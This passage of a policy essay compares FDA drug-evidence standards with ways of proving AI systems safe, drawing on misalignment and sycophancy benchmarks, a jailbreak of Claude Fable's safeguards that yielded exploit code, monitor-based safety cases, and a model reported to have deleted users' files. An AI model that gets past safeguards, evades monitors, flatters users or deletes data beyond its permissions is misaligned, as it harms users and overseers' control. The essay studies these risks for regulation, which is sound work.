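The FDA would still want to know whether this was the only cause that mattered. It warns in the 2023 draft that evidence of mechanism may not be enough when a disease has several causes and the drug acts on only one. A model might give dangerous help because it didn't recognize the request as dangerous, because someone persuaded it, or because it was pursuing a task too single-mindedly. Understanding how it refuses an obviously dangerous request would not explain all of these failures.

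Evidence about how a treatment works can mislead. Certain heart drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, and doctors expected fewer sudden deaths, but deaths rose. For now, interpretability can give moderate support to a narrow claim about a component that researchers have switched on and off, but little support to a claim that a model has no dangerous tendencies.

### Smaller models

A small model is cheap to train and fairly safe to experiment on, so developers use it somewhat as drug companies use mice. The FDA rarely counts animal results as confirmatory evidence. It wants an animal model that has "proved to be translational", meaning that earlier drugs with the same intended effect in people also showed that effect in the animal, at similar levels of exposure. Raver and colleagues complain that meeting this requirement may be impossible for a disease that has no earlier drugs.

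*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of whether agents misbehave on their own initiative, includes three sizes of GPT-5.4. The misalignment rate was 18.5% for the smallest model, 14.3% for the middle one and 12.5% for the largest. In a stripped-down version of the scenarios, the rates were 20.2%, 18.1% and 8.9%. The rate fell as model size increased in both versions, which gives some support for extrapolating across model sizes.

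The amounts are less encouraging. If someone had tested only the two smaller models and assumed the same improvement at the next step, they would have predicted a rate of 10.1% for the largest model in the full scenarios and 16.0% in the stripped-down ones. The first prediction is too low, and the second is nearly twice the true rate.

In other families, even the direction of the difference between larger and smaller models can change. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the 2.5 generation, Pro was more sycophantic, with an average score of 1.94 against Flash's 1.71. In the 3.0 generation, Pro was slightly less sycophantic, at 1.46 against 1.53. A developer who concluded from the 2.5 models that larger models are more sycophantic would have been wrong about the 3.0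 models.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* draws a similar lesson from earlier research, in which some trends reversed as models grew. But it also reports that the way attackers' success rises with their effort looked broadly the same in models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. A developer could use a pattern like that as confirmatory evidence if the same extrapolation had correctly predicted results for several earlier large models. Without such a record, small models are useful for deciding what to test next, as mouse studies normally are in drug development.

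### Earlier models of the same family

If six drugs that block the same receptor all lower blood pressure, a single positive trial of a seventh is fairly convincing. The FDA asks whether the new drug has the same mechanism as the others, whether companies measured similar endpoints, how consistent the effects were, and how many drugs the class contains. Previous versions of a model are an obvious parallel for AI developers.

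But models that share a name, or even a starting model, may not share a mechanism. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models that have the same base architecture but went through different post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. Their safety profiles often differed more than those of models from different developers, so post-training is part of the AI equivalent of a drug's active ingredient.

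Newer models may well improve on older ones, as both Gemini lines did on sycophancy, but they can also get worse, as GPT-6 Astra did on unauthorized attacks in AISI's simulations. Results from earlier models would deserve much weight only if the developer could show that it had changed little and that changes of the same kind had been harmless before. A developer announcing a major advance would find that hard to show.

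### Neighbouring tasks

The strongest kind of confirmatory evidence in the 2026 draft is a controlled trial in a closely related disease. The AI equivalent would be a controlled test of the same system on a closely related task. This is probably the most promising of the seven kinds for AI, because it keeps the system fixed and provides a proper comparison.

It is hard to know which tasks are related. Gray Swan's rankings for cheating on a task and for obeying instructions hidden in a web page were quite different, though a non-specialist might see both as signs of an unreliable agent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* mentions a study of 34 models on a radiology safety benchmark in which safety and accuracy diverged, mainly across different ways of setting the models up. A hospital therefore couldn't take a high accuracy score as confirmation that a system was safe.

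The FDA judges how closely two uses of a drug are related by comparing the diseases, the drug's mechanism in each and the endpoints. AI researchers can compare tasks and endpoints, but they seldom know the mechanism. They could check whether success on one task has predicted success on the other across many earlier models. A filter's performance against requests for one nerve agent may well predict its performance against requests for another, but it is much less likely to predict how the filter handles fraud.

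### Baselines and early experience

A regulator can use natural history data to check whether a trial's control group was typical. In the biology trial, far fewer people succeeded without AI than the planners had expected. Good records of how often novices manage such work by themselves would have shown whether the tasks were unusually hard or the planners had guessed badly. Such records rarely exist for dangerous uses of AI. They can make a comparison more believable, but they provide no evidence about the AI system itself.

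Confirmatory evidence can also mislead. In 2022 the FDA approved Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, on a single trial. Raver and colleagues, who worked on the approval, later wrote that natural history data and an extension of the trial had been an "invaluable source of confirmatory evidence". In March 2024 a larger trial found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug. The extension had followed patients from the original trial, so any chance difference between the two groups at the start would have carried over into it.

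The 2023 draft discusses real-world data mainly as support for new uses of drugs already on the market. A comparable rule would let a developer cite a released model's record to support a new use of that model, but hardly to support a new model. OpenAI's searches of real conversations would do little to support a claim of safety, since they are better at finding failures than at ruling them out.

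As the FDA acknowledges, expanded access usually leaves patchy records. The agency's example of a useful case is an antidote for chemotherapy overdose. The company had collected detailed medical records from many emergency patients, and nearly everyone would have expected those patients to do badly without the drug. Utah's pilots of AI prescribing come fairly close on record-keeping but lack the dramatic contrast with what would have been expected without the treatment. A restricted release of a general-purpose system would provide even weaker evidence if the early customers were careful companies and the worry was about criminals.

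### When nobody knows why it works

Prasad and Makary said that a drug with a "nebulous" mechanism may still need more than one trial, and this exception follows from their argument. They accepted that two trials had made sense when companies tested substances with almost no preclinical promise and couldn't measure intermediate effects. Today, they said, a company can often follow a drug from its target in the body through a series of biological changes to the patient's recovery. If each step goes as expected, the final result is easier to believe. A drug with a vague mechanism has no such steps to check, so the trial is the only evidence that it works.

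A general-purpose AI system is in much the same position. The abilities that let it explain how a vaccine works also let it explain how a virus spreads, and nobody can trace in detail how it decides which answer to give. A known mechanism also helps show how far a result extends. If an antibiotic kills a bacterium in the skin, doctors expect it to have some chance against the same bacterium in bone. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting which tasks a good test result covers.

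A defender of the one-trial route can reply that the claim under review may be much narrower than the product. A filter that reads each request and blocks those about nerve agents has a reasonably specific mechanism, even if the model behind it does not. This argument works well for safeguards, but not for a claim that an AI agent won't misbehave of its own accord.

In 1998 the FDA accepted that a drug's success against one kind of tumour or infection could support a single study in another, but it asked for similarities between the two, such as a common biological origin or similar bacteria. The defender could cite this as a sign that the FDA has long been flexible about some drugs with many uses, though most AI tasks lack such similarities.

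Finally, a very large effect can be convincing even if nobody knows the mechanism. If a safeguard cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 40% to almost nothing, a regulator can believe that it had an effect, but would still need a reason to expect the same effect against attacks that nobody has tried yet. BioSpace reports that drug companies want the FDA to clarify how it will use its discretion to require two trials, and AI developers would surely want similar clarity from their regulator.

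A second automated test costs little, even with new prompts and a different grader, so expense is a poor reason to excuse a developer from running one. Relying on one trial plus confirmatory evidence makes most sense for AI when the trial would be expensive to repeat, such as a laboratory trial with 150 volunteers.

### One filter, two confirmations

Suppose a developer claims that a new filter stops at least 95% of the dangerous answers its model would otherwise give about nerve agents. Testers write 1,000 requests, many of them disguised, and send each one to the model with the filter off and again with it on. An AI judge grades the answers, which carry no label showing which version produced them. The model gives dangerous help 400 times without the filter and 8 times with it, a reduction of 98%. The testers also send harmless chemistry questions, because a filter that blocked everything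 would otherwise get a perfect score.

This is a good controlled test, but the judge may overlook answers that give dangerous instructions in an unusual form, such as computer code, and the filter may well miss the same answers.

The developer offers two pieces of confirmatory evidence. A second laboratory wrote 1,000 new requests and got a similar result using the same AI judge. A red team of chemists, who read the answers themselves, tried for two weeks to get usable instructions past the filter and failed.

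An example with invented but plausible numbers shows what each adds. Before any test, the filter has a 50% chance of working as claimed. Each laboratory test passes a working filter 90% of the time and an inadequate one 2.5% of the time by luck. There is also a 10% chance that the judge's blind spot would let an inadequate filter pass every test. The red team fails to break 80% of working filters and 10% of inadequate ones.

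An inadequate filter then passes the first test with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.025, or about 0.12. Dividing 0.9 by 0.12 gives odds of about 7 to 1 that the filter works. The same method gives the other results.

| Evidence | Chance that the filter works as claimed |
|---|---|
| First test only | 88% |
| First test and second laboratory | 89% |
| First test and red team | 98% |
| All three | 98% |

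The red team's result adds ten percentage points and the second laboratory's adds one, because the chemists would probably have noticed what the judge missed. Judged separately, though, the second laboratory's test looks much stronger. Without the blind spot, passing it would multiply the odds by 36, while the red team's failure multiplies them by only 8.

If the red team had broken the filter, the chance that it works as claimed would be about 64%, even if it had passed both laboratory tests. A developer that left out the red team's result could show a regulator two passes and an 89% chance that the filter works. The FDA's rule that companies must submit unfavourable as well as favourable evidence would matter at least as much for AI as it does for drugs.

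## How AI releases are decided now

No US law requires approval before an AI system is released. In June 2026, however, the federal government forced a leading AI system offline three days after its launch, then persuaded a second developer to hold back its next model. The government did not publish a test that either system had failed.

### An order that rules out licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. In the same 60 days, agencies were to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government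 access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Under the order, none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Unlike a drug company, a developer may release its product without submitting evidence.

The threshold also only determines which models the government would like to examine. A model above it is good at hacking but may be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough, and the order sets no standard for those safeguards. The order also doesn't set up any benchmark for help with biological weapons or for agents that exceed their permissions.

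### Claude Fable goes offline

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release.

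On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick used powers from a 2018 export-control law, according to teiss. iTnews reports that the letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. That risk would be a reason to worry if the models were dangerous, but it isn't evidence that they were.

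The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

Officials described a much worse problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to the company replied that officials had asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes without giving any details,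 and that it had never refused to fix anything.

The two sides disagreed about what the workaround let people do that they couldn't already do with other tools, and testers could measure this. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

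This was a comparison with a control, and it is the best evidence either side made public. But it came from the company that wanted its product back, and it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. A more skilled attacker might have got more out of the same technique. The government could have answered with its own tests, but the legal analysis website Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis.

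### What brought it back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of approved US organizations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which it says stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The 99% figure is for a technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop, so it shows that the fix worked but is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop new ones. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise, and says it is probably impossible to make any model immune to every jailbreak.

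Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI judged the old safeguards to be that strong, it is unclear which test result justified taking the model offline.

The department's own explanation relied less on tests. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick refers to a new evaluation of "diversion risks". Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the 30 June letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to report security risks, disclose malicious activity and work with the government on how to release future models. The FDA also accepts promises from drug companies, but normally only in addition to a trial.

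Anthropic concluded that governments "have no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a way to score them on four criteria:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

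By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. The scale would help the two sides argue about the same thing, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies recalling a product.

### OpenAI's customer list

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. The stated reason was security concerns. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

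The next day, OpenAI started with a small group of customers, "at their request", according to a company post quoted by Fortune (2026). Its executives couldn't explain how the White House chose among customers, but they sent the government a list and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

The restrictions had been lifted by 8 July. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) attributes this to technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied having cleared the model, saying that no clearance was necessary. If so, the delay was voluntary and there was no decision for anyone to justify.

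Later in July the press reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and databases. A review of hacking ability might not have covered that fault, so customers could not treat the end of the restrictions as a sign that the model was safe to use.

### Whether this was worse than an FDA

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern a fast-moving technology, but argues that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 was "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". An agency set up by Congress has to act on technical grounds tied to specific risks, publish its reasons and let companies appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

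Cato also concludes that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable episode is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had worked with the government on tests before the launch. It is better evidence that cooperating didn't protect the company, which is arguably a worse problem for a voluntary system.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the government's order against Anthropic before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models, and that a letter of this kind, unlike an export licence, didn't require review by other departments. He said companies that ignored the executive order's voluntary route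 now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

If a public model really could break into computer systems on request, officials could not wait months for a hearing, and publishing the technique would help attackers. The drug law also allows for emergencies. Since 1962 the health secretary has been able to suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. The secretary must then give the company prompt notice and the chance of an expedited hearing. The Commerce Department acted about as fast, but without the hearing. Cato is therefore right on its main point, though the FDA compares well largely because Congress gave it a procedure and a definition of evidence, not because it is gentler with companies.

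### A framework the public can't read

White House officials announced on 3 August that the voluntary AI testing framework was finished. They would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the testing metrics were also undisclosed.

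The next day officials went through the framework with more than a dozen companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that it exempts open models, which anyone can download and modify. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft argue that such models improve competition and help people defend their systems. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas it can switch off one that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did. Evidence before release therefore matters most for the models that the framework exempts.

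Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House what criteria it used to assess models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the arrangement soft compliance, because a company can't really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

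Secrecy is partly justified here, because it helps keep test questions out of training data and stops a developer from aiming just below the threshold. But the government could keep its questions secret and still publish the kinds of test it runs, the comparison it makes and what happens to a model that does badly.

The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up some of its terms as "police yourselves".

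In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force told AI companies to report incidents and began work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The deadline falls in February 2027.

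The administration has also considered a more permanent body. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organization that the US brokerage industry funds to police itself under government supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written partly by former government AI officials, reports that the White House was reviewing a similar plan and warns that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". To keep the industry from setting its own standards, the article recommends that no AI company should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

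Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it is not trying to impose requirements.

### What the states and the EU require

State laws are public and binding, but they mostly require a developer to explain and follow its own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework describing how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards and how they review both before deployment. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent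 to which outside evaluators took part.

The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a developer breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But it does not set a maximum acceptable probability of that harm, the tests a developer must run or the results it must get. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to write a vague one. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. One such choice is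 how much detail to expect in these frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor and legislature dropped that clause in later amendments. The clause was vague, but no other provision would have made it illegal to release some models however openly the developer had described them.

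Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. Audits should make it harder for a company to claim that it ran tests it never ran. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find only whether the company followed it, not whether the framework was good enough. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release, when the company has already replaced it.

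The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

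The phrase "state of the art" is as open-ended as the drug law's "all methods reasonably applicable". The protocols are not standardized yet either, so for now developers rely largely on a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in 2025. Under the code, a developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, in which it applies acceptance criteria it chose itself. The code also lets developers do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. That is reasonable for small updates, but safety can gradually decline when each model only has to be about as safe as the last.

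The EU comes closest to the drug law's safety requirement, with compulsory tests and a regulator that can take a product off the market. But EU law has no counterpart to the "substantial evidence" standard. Developers also don't have to wait for the Commission's approval, so a model can usually go on sale even if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Thresholds the developer sets

In practice, the developer decides what is enough for release. Anthropic uses capability thresholds, descriptions of dangerous abilities that it links in advance to stricter safeguards. A model that crosses a threshold can still go on sale if those safeguards are in place.

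Two such thresholds apply to chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known weapons, and Anthropic already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

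A company must also decide what to do when its tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for needing them. Anthropic's own rule put the burden of proof on the company, as the drug law does on a drug maker. But a company can change its own rules, and the pressure to do so is greatest when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

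### How a safety case works

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, after pausing work on its most capable models for 11 days. The company now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases for these decisions.

The author of a safety case starts with a specific claim, splits it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each. Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new coding agent. The main claim might be that the agent will not cause serious damage in three months of internal use. To support it, the company could argue that:

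1. the agent can reach only the systems on a fixed list;
2. a monitor would notice an attempt to go beyond them;
3. staff could stop the agent before it did much harm;
4. the agent could not disable the monitor;
5. nobody will change these arrangements during the three months.

For the second claim, testers might tell an agent to misbehave and count how often the monitor catches it. For the fourth, a red team could attack the monitor. A reviewer then looks for weak evidence, a missing claim or a single flaw that would undermine several claims.

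Writing the argument out also shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If the conclusion depends on all five claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 77% sure of the conclusion, assuming the doubts are independent. A company can justify more confidence by adding safeguards that back one another up, so that the conclusion still holds if one fails.

In a safety case, the developer chooses both the claim and the evidence, whereas the drug law fixes the kind of study that can prove a company's claim. The safety case suits AI better in one respect, because nobody knows enough to write a permanent list of required tests, and a company can drop a test that is no longer informative. But a reviewer has no simple ground for refusal like the one the FDA used against the enzyme tablets. The reviewer has to find the flaw in the argument, usually while knowing less about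 the system than the developer does.

Other industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can be done badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called that document "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with about 30 years of service must be safe, so they didn't look hard for evidence that it wasn't.

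An AI developer about to launch a product it is proud of could easily make the same mistake. One defence is to have someone else write the case against launching and to give the decision to a person who doesn't gain from the launch. Another is to require certain studies however strong the argument is, so that nobody overlooks a missing test because the case is well written.

### Amodei's outline and "regulatory capture"

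Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants to make much of this compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require the leading developers to assess risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

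A drug law controls sales, but an AI developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months before selling it. Several of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened during training or internal work, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent them.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules and uses them for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable because tests and resident evaluators cost a company with billions in revenue relatively little but could keep a small competitor out, and because the big developers employ most of the people who know how to design the tests. Cato gives capture as a reason to oppose any vetting regime. Exempting smaller developers would reduce the problem, though a new company whose model was just as dangerous would eventually have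 to comply.

But a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so the objection does not show that the tests are unnecessary. It is strongest against whoever writes the pass mark. The present arrangement also carries this danger, since developers set their own thresholds and negotiate with the White House in private. Amodei's proposed power to block risky training would also need a published definition of "risky". Without one, officials could use the power as unpredictably as they used export controls against his company in June.

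## What a general-purpose system would have to prove

Nobody can define "too risky" for an AI system without first saying what the system is for. A drug's label names an indication, but a general-purpose AI system has none. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers call such models "taskless", and asks how a regulator could write standards for a product that nobody engineered for a particular job. Crash tests, by contrast, are useful because engineers know roughly how cars crash.

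A regulator could approve particular uses, approve the model against a list of hazards, or demand proof only of the claims the developer makes.

### Approving uses, and the off-label problem

Nolla's AI can prescribe from a short list of acne treatments to people in Utah, so a regulator knows what to test. The FDA handles medical devices in much the same way, and Guha and colleagues count 950 AI devices that it had approved by August 2024. But someone with a rash could also photograph it and ask an ordinary chatbot. A regulator that approved only specific uses would study the acne product closely but never examine the chatbot.

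Drug law has a version of this problem. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may legally prescribe it for others, a practice called off-label prescribing, but the company may not promote those unapproved uses. In 2006 David Radley and colleagues estimated that about a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. So the law controls what a company may claim about a drug much more tightly than how doctors use it.

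Off-label prescribing is tolerable largely because the doctor can lose their licence, can be sued, and can ask what else the patient is taking. A chatbot has no label, so all of its uses are off-label, and its user usually has nobody in the doctor's position.

Some drug hazards are present whatever the drug is used for. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and doctors were soon prescribing it mostly for cancer. Because it could cause birth defects, the FDA allowed only registered doctors and pharmacies to supply it, and required pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could become pregnant. Those controls applied to every use of the drug, not just the leprosy treatment. An AI regulator could likewise require a system to have a safeguard against helping with nerve agents, whatever else people use it for.

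### A list of hazards, or only the developer's claims

If a regulator approves a model by checking it against a list of hazards, the developer can test for weapons or hacking once, and every company that builds on the model benefits. But the list has to contain the right hazards. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Sam Altman gave the example of testing before release whether a model could copy itself and escape (quoted by the AI Now Institute). GPT-5.6 Sol, which the press reported in 2026 had deleted users' files, could have passed that test. A regulator can add file deletion to the list, but probably only after someone has lost files.

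Products built on a model also bring hazards. A hospital may connect the model to patient records and give it instructions that the model's developer never tested. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that evaluations of a model are useful but can't by themselves show that such products are safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

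A rule that required developers to prove only what they claim would be closest to the drug law's effectiveness test, in which the company chooses the effect it has to prove. But developers could easily avoid the rule by not making claims. Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT included voting information compiled with election officials, so under this rule it would have had to show that the information was accurate. A rival that made no such claim would not have had to show this, even if voters asked it the same questions.

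Congress created a similar incentive for dietary supplements in 1994. A company can sell a herbal pill without proving to the FDA that it works, as long as it doesn't claim that the pill treats a disease. A drug company can't avoid that proof by making no claims, because it needs an indication to get approval. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose AI are much less likely to make specific, testable claims. The Federal Trade Commission can ask companies to substantiate their advertising, but that helps only when the advertising makes a definite claim.

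A mixed arrangement is probably best. The law could require developers to make and prove a claim about each of a few severe hazards, such as help with biological weapons. Specialist agencies could approve high-risk uses such as prescribing, and advertising law could cover the rest. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes a similar division, with one approval for the model and another for high-risk uses. The model's approval would cover risks that arise in every setting, leaving those that depend on the setting to the regulator of that field.

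### The conditions that make drug approval work

Even a short list of hazards needs a regulator that can enforce it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what allows the FDA to do its job. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The power to refuse makes the tests better, because companies run more of them than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's methods. A drug company also has an incentive to behave well because it will need the regulator's approval for other drugs later.

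Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works only under certain conditions, which AI meets poorly.

The regulator must be able to identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model may go through further training, or another company may build it into software that gives it new abilities. It is then unclear whether the result is a new product and whether test results for the original still apply.

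The risks also have to be measurable. Drug regulators can't foresee every harm, but they know where to look for most of them. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and long experience of its effects. With AI, people can name some hazards but can't assign a probability to them, and there are probably others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

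A regulator must be able to see that testing and development are happening. A company has to register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people, and its trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and outside scientists. An AI developer, by contrast, can train and test a model privately. A government can arrange extensive observation if it wants to, as it does with banks. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

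Finally, the regulator must be able to stop people from evading the rules. Insurers generally won't pay for an unapproved drug, but someone can steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or develop a similar model abroad. Responsibility is also divided. The company that decides how to use a model may lack the access and expertise to test it, while the developer may not know what its customers have changed.

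Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks the most serious obstacles, but they don't conclude that approval is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and the 1906 law that began it let federal officials act only after a drug was on sale.

### Aircraft certification and a gate that starts light

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) favors copying the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and on tests that show whether the aircraft meets each one. In Salvador's version for AI, the regulator would authorize a large training run before it started, agree on the requirements with the developer while the model was training, and check the experiments against each one. The certificate would state how the developer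 may deploy the model, and the regulator could order a recall.

The advance authorization improves on a drug-style gate because somebody could steal a model or use it inside the company long before it goes on sale. The list also suits AI better than one pivotal trial because it can cover many hazards. But Salvador acknowledges the same gaps that Carpenter and Ezell found: nobody yet knows how to write a comprehensive list or design reliable experiments for every item on it.

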